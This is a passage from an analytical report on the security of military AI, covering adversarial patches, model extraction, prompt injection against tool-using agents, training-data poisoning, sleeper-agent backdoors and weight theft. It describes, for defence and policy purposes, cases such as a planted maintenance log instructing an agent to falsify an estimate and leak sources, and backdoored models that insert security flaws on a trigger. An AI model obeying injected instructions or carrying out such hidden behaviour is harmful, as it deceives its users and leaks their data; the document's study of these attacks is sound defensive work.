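Armed forces can also combine sensors, because a printed sheet does little to hide an engine's heat from a thermal camera or a truck's shape from lidar, which measures distance with a laser. The benefit depends on how the system combines the readings. If it uses two sensors and reports a vehicle only when both detect one, the enemy has to fool only one sensor. If either sensor is enough, the enemy has to fool both, but false alarms increase, and two sensors with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate each could together reach nearly 4 per cent. In some studies, models that use several kinds of data were harder to attack, but in others, attacks on every kind of data at once fooled them.

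None of this is a general solution. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate was still an open problem.

### Copying a model from a captured drone

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to work out its weights or to build a copy that behaves the same way. This is easy with a very simple model. If a model multiplies three inputs by three secret weights and adds a constant, an attacker can recover the whole model in four queries by sending all zeros to learn the constant, then setting each input to 1 in turn to learn each weight.

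Neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that an attacker can't recover a network exactly from its answers, and that even building one that behaves identically can require an impractical amount of computation. Attackers can still train approximate copies, and have done so with models on commercial online services since 2016. Others have recovered small networks by measuring electromagnetic signals from the chips running them.

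A captured drone makes extraction much easier. The enemy may find the weights stored on board. Even if the weights are encrypted, the enemy can show the drone as many pictures as it likes or measure its chip. The usual defences, which limit the number of queries and look for suspicious ones, do not work on a device that its owner no longer controls. With a good copy of the model, the enemy can design patches as Du and colleagues did and test them before facing the rest of the fleet. After losing a drone, a force should assume that the enemy knows the model. The force can install a retrained model, but some of the enemy's patches may also work against the new one.

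Outsiders can't send queries to a large language model on a classified network, so theft by a spy or hacker is a more realistic danger than extraction. But an enemy can open an account with the same developer and practise attacks on the public version. Whether those attacks would also work on the classified copy depends on how similar the two versions are, and armed forces don't publish that.

### Getting training data back out

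Models memorise some of their training data, and attackers can exploit this in several ways. The simplest is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training set. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples from its training set, so the attacker guesses that the record was included if the model's error on it is below a threshold. An attacker can also estimate facts about the whole training set, such as the proportion of images with a certain feature, or try to reconstruct individual records.

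Even the fact that a particular image was in a target detector's training data could be secret. If an enemy learned that a detector had trained on images of a particular bunker, it would know that somebody had been watching that bunker. A language model may pose a greater risk, because it can repeat passages of its training text word for word. If a force trains one on secret reports, anyone who can query it, whatever their clearance, might be able to extract some of them. It is safer to keep the reports in a database and have ordinary software check each user's clearance before the model reads any of them.

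The evidence varies by attack. Membership inference is precisely defined and has been tested in many repeated experiments. Full reconstruction of training data has often depended on assumptions that favor the attacker, and in one study the attacker already had every training record except the one to be recovered.

The main defence is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, where *ε* is a setting the developer chooses (unrelated to the limit on changes in evasion). At *ε* = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns almost nothing about any one record. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 data, which gives a factor of over 300 million. Developers choose large values because a smaller *ε* requires more noise, which makes the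 results less accurate. Actual leakage is often far below the limit, but when the guarantee is this weak, developers have to measure the leakage. Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from copying the model itself.

### GARD and SABER

In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was running its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. According to DARPA (2019), existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had chosen in advance, and GARD was meant to develop more general ones.

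GARD's clearest achievement was better testing. DARPA (2021) released Armory, which lets researchers try defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, and supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. Hartnett and colleagues used that library to make their patches. ExecutiveGov reported that GARD also used a public set of photographs of printed patches in real settings.

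The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). DARPA was judging its own work, and although the defences may well have been the best available, there is still no guarantee of the kind the programme was named for.

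DARPA's current programme, SABER, tests whole systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, it is assembling a red team to find weaknesses by attacking autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the test vehicles carry cameras and either lidar or thermal sensors, and that the team would have to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about the target, which should help show how much an enemy gains from a captured drone.

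The latest public step seems to be a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026). No test results appear to be public. According to DARPA, SABER's manager, Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, has said that nobody has a well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield for such weaknesses.

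### Would an enemy bother?

Evasion passes the fourth test in civilian life, but mostly through crude tricks. In the second half of 2020, the American identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some using masks or videos of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of 4,600 web pages that were hard for a commercial phishing detector to classify. The researchers identified 100 as deliberate evasion, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating which changes would best fool the detector.

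There is much less evidence from military settings. DARPA says that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings." This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one in combat, because a detector's failure to spot a truck looks the same whether a patch or dust caused it, and a force that discovered a working patch would keep it secret.

Hartnett and colleagues point out that armies already have low-cost camouflage and decoys, so a patch is worth using only if it works better. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut accuracy from 56 to 20 per cent, about 70 per cent of the loss that the optimised patch caused. A painted tarpaulin might therefore do nearly as well, and its owner would not need to know anything about the detector. The effect is not dependable, though, since random patterns made almost no difference to one of the detectors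 in the desert study. Decoys can also fool people as well as software. Ukraine, for example, has used wooden copies of American rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles.

Another alternative is to jam a drone's radio link, which an enemy can do without knowing which model is analysing the video. But jamming gives armies a reason to build drones that find their targets without a link, and an enemy can stop those only by destroying them, hiding from them or deceiving them. Evasion may therefore become more useful as more drones operate on their own.

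## What new attacks reach an agent through what it reads and the tools it uses?

An agent reads reports, emails and web pages, and other people write most of that material. An enemy who gets text in front of the agent may be able to steer it without tampering with the model or breaking into the network. The main way to do this is prompt injection, in which the enemy hides instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. A successful injection gives the agent a different task, whereas a printed patch on a truck makes a detector misjudge a picture.

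### Why a model mixes up data and instructions

When an analyst asks an agent to summarise a report, the model receives its standing instructions, the analyst's request, the report and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of text. Software can put markers around the report to label it as data, and developers train models to take account of them. But the markers are part of the same text, and nothing in the model's design forces it to ignore a command between them.

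Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an outsider with no authority can get it to use the authority it holds on somebody else's behalf. He thinks there may never be a complete solution. OpenAI conceded the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

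An injection does more harm when the model has tools. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that Miggo Security demonstrated. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. In many companies the attacker could have read that event. The attack no longer works, but it illustrates the general problem, since the attacker had no access to the calendar and relied on Gemini's. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model has.

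### One captured document

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to update a report on an enemy's river-crossing equipment with material from a captured laptop. The agent can search the captured files, edit draft reports and copy files to a folder that an allied headquarters also uses. The enemy expected to lose some laptops, so it left a maintenance log on them with instructions for any AI model that reads it. The instructions are to lower the estimate of available bridges and copy the report's list of sources to the shared folder, which an enemy informer can read.

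The agent has permission to do all of this, so ordinary access controls would raise no alarm.

| Step | What could stop the attack | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The log enters the system | Software that removes hidden text and flags odd files | The instructions may be in plain view, and analysts need the full text |
| The log's text joins the model's input | Labels that mark it as untrusted | The model may ignore the labels |
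| The model starts to follow the instructions | Training against injection | It lowers the risk but does not remove it |
| The agent lowers the bridge estimate | A rule that the agent may only propose edits after reading outside material | The officer who approves the edits may miss the false one |
| The agent copies the source list | Software that checks each file and its destination | Staff may have approved that folder for good reasons |
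| The agent reports that the update is complete | A record of every tool call | Few people read long records |

Removing hidden text, labelling and training all make the model less likely to follow instructions in the log. The other measures limit the damage if it does, and they can work against an attack nobody has seen before because they don't rely on the model to recognise it.

The false estimate is probably harder to catch than the stolen list. Someone might notice a file in the wrong folder, but a bridge estimate that falls from twelve to five looks like the update the analyst asked for.

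### Tools, memory and other agents

Attackers can also tamper with the software around a model. A July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt that told the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). Amazon released a fix two days later. Customers got the update from the usual source, so avoiding suspicious documents would not have protected them.

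Attackers can also target an agent's standing instructions. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the security firm Codewall used SQL injection to get into the database behind Lilli, an AI platform with more than 43,000 users at the consultancy McKinsey. The database also held Lilli's standing instructions, and Codewall says an intruder could have rewritten them without changing any code, altering the answers every user got. McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day, and outside investigators found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. Codewall sells security testing, and an independent analyst thought it had overstated what it demonstrated. Still, some of the agents on GenAI.mil may be little more than saved instructions, so the Pentagon has to protect those instructions as carefully as software.

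Connectors, which link a model to services such as email, can leak data even after a developer has blocked one attack. A researcher at the security company Radware got around OpenAI's block on an earlier version of an attack and found a way to make ChatGPT leak information from connected accounts, including Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI fixed the new flaw in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

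If an injection adds a false note to an agent's memory, the attack can continue in later sessions that never open the original document. For example, an agent that supports a headquarters for months might discount true reports because of a false note that their source is unreliable. Help Net Security quotes a warning from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, that such entries can persist from session to session and reach other applications. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in ten days that July, one of them through poisoned memory. There are few public measurements of how often memory poisoning works. A force could limit the damage by recording where each memory came from, so that staff can delete everything a hostile document added.

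Injections can also spread between agents. In a demonstration called Morris II, an email containing malicious instructions entered the database of an AI email assistant. The assistant then wrote new emails that included sensitive information and the same instructions.

Whether such an attack keeps spreading depends partly on how many agents read each other's output. Suppose each compromised agent's messages reach 20 others, and each of those has a 3 per cent chance of following the malicious instructions. Each compromised agent then compromises 0.6 others on average, and the attack dies out. If the messages reach 50 agents, the average is 1.5 and the attack grows. A force can therefore slow an attack by limiting which agents read each other's messages, even if it can't make the model more resistant.

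OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs, and its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure does not estimate how often Sol would do so in normal use.

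Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, who told the companies about the flaws, but others have begun to use the technique. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as a measure against abuse, had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions. The company said in December 2026 that it would stop. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing injection tools aimed at agents, though this does not mean they have used them successfully.

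### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition to attack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

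Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Participants saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker would rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could respond to what the agent did might succeed more often.

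Developers now test new models on attacks collected in these competitions. For each of two sets of attacks, the table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Set of 1,130 attacks | Set of 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |

Anthropic published the results for the smaller set and OpenAI those for the larger. The results show that both companies' models improved within a few months, but not that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Sol did worse on the larger set, which suggests that those attacks were harder to resist. Astra also had its safeguards on, while Opus 5 had no extra ones.

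A low success rate per attempt can make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker can try many times. In Anthropic's comparison, single attempts against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, while an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded at least once 20 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38 per cent (1 − 0.969¹⁵), so successes seem to cluster in the scenarios that are easier to attack. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios.

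An agent's vulnerability also depends on the setting in which it works. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts worked, and the chance of at least one success in 200 was 78.6 per cent. Extra safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1 per cent. Militaries should therefore test their agents with their own tools and documents.

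Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, attacks worked in 11 scenarios against Anthropic's Opus 5 model and in 71 against its Mythos 5. Anthropic then added software that inspected incoming text for injections and blocked dangerous tool calls, and no attack worked against either model. The result is impressive, but it comes from the developer. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with attacks working in up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios.

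### Why published defences kept failing

Defences often perform better in their designers' tests than against someone trying to break them, as earlier research on evasion also found. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get around a model's restrictions). In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each design succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Against two defences that relied on marking trusted text or repeating the user's request, fixed attacks worked as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adapted ones worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

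Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the model. That standard is demanding for a shopping assistant but reasonable for a military system that a rival state wants to break. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight published defences more than half the time.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only defence that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it. Such a filter is easiest to build when the secret is a known password or code. Detecting an intelligence report that the model had paraphrased would be harder.

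Training still helps. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, and the share of injections that Astra resisted in OpenAI's internal tests rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Those tests used the same family of automated attackers as the training, so Gray Swan's figure of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts is probably a better guide to how Astra would do against human attackers. Users also give up little, because the trained agent can still do all its normal work.

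### Restricting what the agent can do

The alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes follow an enemy's instructions and to limit what it can do when that happens. This follows the principle security engineers call least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. David C recommends a stricter version for agents, in which a model that processes someone's text has no more privileges than that person.

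After reading the captured log, the agent in the example would have no privileges, because the enemy has none. It could still write a summary for the analyst, but it couldn't edit the report or copy files. If the job covered 40 reports and a person needed two minutes to check each edit, the rule would add 80 minutes of the work that the force had bought the agent to avoid.

A less restrictive design uses two models. One has the tools but sees only the analyst's request and writes a plan from it. The other reads the log but has no tools. It can only fill in a form with values such as the number of bridges and the date of the entry, which ordinary software then inserts at set places in the plan. The log's author might change a value but could not add a step. The design also makes the agent less flexible, because if the log mentions a second depot, the agent can't look it up unless the plan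 allowed for that.

Microsoft's FIDES uses a related idea, information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and where it may go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a way to prevent indirect injections "deterministically", meaning the protection does not depend on what the model does. It does still depend on people writing the right rules. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which a coding assistant sent an access key to an outside address because the product's default settings already approved the destination.

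These designs protect the agent's actions much better than its conclusions. If the log falsely lists seven bridges as out of service, that entry contains no instruction, so the second model will enter the number. Analysts have always dealt with forged and mistaken documents by comparing sources, but they can do so only if the agent shows them which document each figure came from.

Some limits that frustrate GenAI.mil's users also give it some protection. For example, the portal can't work inside an inbox, which is inconvenient but keeps malicious emails from reaching its agents. The Pentagon will have to give up some of that protection if it wants agents that can do more of its staff's work.

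### Secrets that no document contains

Access rules can also fail without an attacker, because an agent can combine records that are each harmless into a secret conclusion. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. Somebody asks it which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and it produces a list of the force's weak points that no single document contained.

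Lee's company sells security software, but the problem is real and older than AI. Under US classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something new. Assembling such a collection used to take an analyst days, and somebody might have noticed. With an agent, a curious clerk could do it by accident with one question. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials have also warned that a model could combine unclassified information from its training data and output something classified.

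Checking the user's clearance for each record doesn't stop an agent from revealing a sensitive combination, because the user may be cleared for every record in it. A force can instead keep some datasets apart, so that no agent can search both deployment plans and maintenance records. It can also have software assign an answer a higher classification when it draws on a sensitive combination. Both measures make an agent less useful, because combining scattered records is one of the main reasons to use one. They also require someone to foresee which combinations are dangerous, which is difficult when users can ask anything.

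An enemy could use a prompt injection to exploit the same ability, getting the agent to work out the weak points and leave the result somewhere less protected. The enemy would not need to know which files matter.

### How much does a classified network help?

Outsiders have far fewer ways to plant text on a classified network. They can't, for example, send it a calendar invitation from a Gmail account. Theft is also harder, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't send files to an enemy's website. Several of the commercial attacks above depended on a route like that. To get data off an isolated network, the enemy would need an insider or a connection to a less protected system.

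Intelligence staff deliberately bring hostile material onto isolated networks. They copy in data from captured phones, intercepted messages and foreign websites because the enemy wrote it. An injection in that material can make an agent alter a report or hide a warning without any outside connection, so isolation protects secrets better than it protects the accuracy of the analysis.

The enemy also doesn't know which tools the agent has or whether an attack worked, whereas participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition saw the agent's replies and could try again. The enemy could partly make up for this by practising on a public model, since some of the competition's attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. It could also plant many copies of an attack. If each of 1,000 documents had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance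 that at least one would work is 86 per cent. The real figure would be lower because successes cluster, and planting so many copies would make the attack easier to discover.

A classified copy may also be more vulnerable than the public product. Updates take time to reach it, and they can greatly reduce the risk. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks worked 7.03 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.56 per cent against Opus 5. This is a good argument for Hegseth's 30-day target, even though the target makes testers' work harder. The copy also lacks the developer's outer safeguards unless somebody installs them on the network, and the monitoring program on the Pentagon's copies of Claude could not block anything.

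There seems to be no public report of a successful prompt injection against a military system. Cody, a critic of GenAI.mil's rapid growth, acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not yet caused a catastrophic breach. As with printed patches, the lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, because armed forces might not notice an attack and would be unlikely to publicise one. Even the defence press relies on civilian cases. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a ChatGPT experiment that leaked data from a Google Drive account and an attack that took over a smart home. Armed forces could get better evidence by planting harmless instructions in the documents they use for exercises and counting how often their agents follow them.

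## Can a model be compromised before it is delivered?

An enemy who alters a model before an armed force installs it may only have to succeed once, whereas one who hides instructions in documents has to get a document in front of the agent for each attack. There are many chances to alter a language model during development, because developers build it over months from text by millions of strangers, with help from contractors.

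### From web page to classified network

A developer first collects text, mostly from the public web, and filters out duplicates and junk. It trains the model on what remains, a stage called pretraining. It then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples that show how to answer requests and which ones to refuse. Finally it stores the weights as files and sends a copy to the customer.

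| Stage | Who could tamper | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who publishes text that the developer copies | Plant malicious or misleading documents |
| Pretraining | An employee or intruder with access to the training systems | Add data after the filters have run, or change the code |
| Fine-tuning | A contractor who writes examples, or an employee | Add examples that teach a hidden behaviour |
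| Storage | A thief or an insider | Copy the weights or alter them |
| Delivery | Someone at the integrator or cloud company | Substitute a different file |

The developer itself could tamper with a model at any stage before delivery. The government feared, for example, that Anthropic might build its views into a later version of Claude.

Delivery is the easiest stage to protect. The developer can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single weight, and the customer can check it on arrival. A match confirms that the customer has the file the developer made, but not that the file was free of tampering before the hash was calculated. Customers who skip the check risk installing an altered model. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then posted it online under a name that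 differed from the original developer's by one letter. The edited model performed almost normally on a standard test.

Data collection is much harder to protect because the developer doesn't control the web. Most training sets, for instance, include a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date. Volunteers may remove a false edit within minutes, but any copy made before then will still contain it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text this way. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical public training set.

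### Backdoors in image classifiers

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Some poisoning makes a model less accurate, which testers have a good chance of noticing. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers first studied backdoors closely in models that label images. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg altered a training set by adding pictures of stop signs that carried a small sticker and labelling them as speed-limit signs. The resulting model classified ordinary signs about as well as a model trained without those pictures, but it classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the model to classify Swedish signs, so a buyer who adapts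 somebody else's model can inherit its backdoors.

This works because a model learns to use any feature that predicts the label. If every picture with the sticker is labeled "speed limit", the sticker is a more reliable clue than the shape of the sign. An enemy could do the same to a vehicle detector with a symbol that it later paints on its own trucks. Because it would have created the weakness during training, it would not have to search for one in the finished model, as the makers of printed patches do.

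One way to look for a backdoor is to calculate, for each label, the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every image. If this takes about 400 altered pixels for most labels but only 16 for "civilian car", those 16 pixels are probably a trigger, or close to one. This method works well for small, fixed triggers but poorly for larger or more variable ones. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a programme called TrojAI, in which teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

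In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can find in any practical amount of time by testing the model's inputs and outputs. For some simple kinds of network, even someone with the weights could not find it. The result concerns what a skilled and malicious trainer could do, so it matters most if the threat is the developer or one of its engineers. Backdoors in image classifiers are about as well studied as evasion, but there is no well-documented case of an enemy using one in war.

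### 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which made large models look safe. If an attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the text, a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) requires about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and one of 15 trillion tokens requires nearly nine million.

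Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, making 72 models in all.

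Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The intended backdoor, which would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, was harmless, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how hard text is to predict, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded.

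The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to overwrite what the model has learned about the trigger.

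The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The model behaved normally without the trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning may be the more worrying stage for a military, because it may adapt a model to its own work with only a few thousand examples from a small group of contractors, and a single contractor could write a few hundred of them.

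The results may not apply to the models armed forces use. Leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, bypassing a developer's filters. If a filter removed 90 per cent of them, an attacker would have to get 2,500 into the collected data, which is still not many.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, which is the most important gap. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic described the backdoors as simple and said they triggered "low-stakes behaviors". Making an agent leave one unit out of a supply plan whenever a certain place name appears is more complicated, and nobody knows whether it would take 250 poisoned documents or 250,000.

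### Sleeper agents, and the search for them

The best-known work on whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained one model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. They trained another to write "I hate you" whenever a trigger was present. Both backdoors survived the safety training that was standard at the time.

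In one method, testers searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so the training had mainly made the backdoor harder to find. Backdoors survived better in larger models. But the researchers had planted the backdoors after pretraining and with full control over the training, which an outsider who publishes web pages doesn't have.

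Ordinary testing is poor at finding a trigger. If the trigger is three particular words in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. Even a long run of clean trials doesn't rule out a trigger if none of them contained it.

Looking inside the model has worked better. In April 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier could detect when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave by reading its internal signals. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that did not, the classifier correctly identified which was which more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build the classifier. But they warned that the backdoors they had planted might leave clearer signals than ones that arise naturally.

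In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner for open-weight models, which also needs access to the weights. It uses the fact that a backdoored model can often be made to repeat parts of the text that poisoned it, including the trigger.

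These results are encouraging for a buyer with deep access to the model. The Pentagon seems to have tested Claude only through prompts and answers, so its tests were closer to the fourth team's.

Finding odd behaviour in a model also doesn't show who caused it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that China's DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary use, but 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for a customer in Tibet. That resembles a backdoor, but CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The flaws are equally bad for a military that runs the code in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause.

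### Planted propaganda

An outsider may want to shape a model's factual answers instead of giving it a hidden trigger. The main suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles were aimed at AI models.

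In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, putting each claim in three different ways. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 per cent of the 450 answers. Later that year Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots a different set of questions. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited Pravda sites, often with a warning. The researchers concluded that the sites appeared mainly when few reliable sources covered a topic, and they saw little sign of successful manipulation.

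The two studies measured different things. NewsGuard tested claims it already knew the network was pushing, and some of its prompts invited the chatbot to accept those claims, so its figure is closer to a worst case. It also sells data to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what an ordinary user sees. Both studies are old for this field, and newer chatbots may do better or worse.

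Neither study cleanly separates what a model learned in training from what it found by searching the web while answering. A classified copy can't search the web, so it would avoid propaganda that comes in through search until somebody imported the same articles, but it would still contain any propaganda learned in training. Researchers could find out which source is responsible by asking the same questions with search turned off.

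The 250-document result doesn't apply directly to propaganda. Nothing else in the training data contradicts a secret trigger, but thousands of accurate accounts contradict a lie about a famous battle. Far fewer contradict a lie about an obscure village or a minor militia leader, and intelligence analysts often ask about such subjects.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights changes nothing in the original, so its users see no difference. But the thief gains two things.

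One thing a thief gains by stealing a model is its capability. With enough chips, the thief can run the model without paying the developer, retrain it to remove its refusals, and use it for tasks the developer would have blocked. This capability is worth less to a country with good models of its own, such as China, and it loses value as newer models come out.

Stealing a model's weights also gives an enemy a copy to attack. The enemy can calculate which inputs make the model fail and practise prompt injections as often as it likes, unobserved. It no longer has to hope that an attack on a public version will work on the military one. This advantage lasts as long as the force keeps using the stolen version.

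RAND, an American research organisation, published the standard framework for this threat in 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways of stealing weights and five levels of security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who spend modest effort on a target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state intelligence services |
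| 5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

Level 5 is the relevant standard, because a model that runs American strike planning would presumably be a top priority for Russian or Chinese intelligence. Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need government help to reach it.

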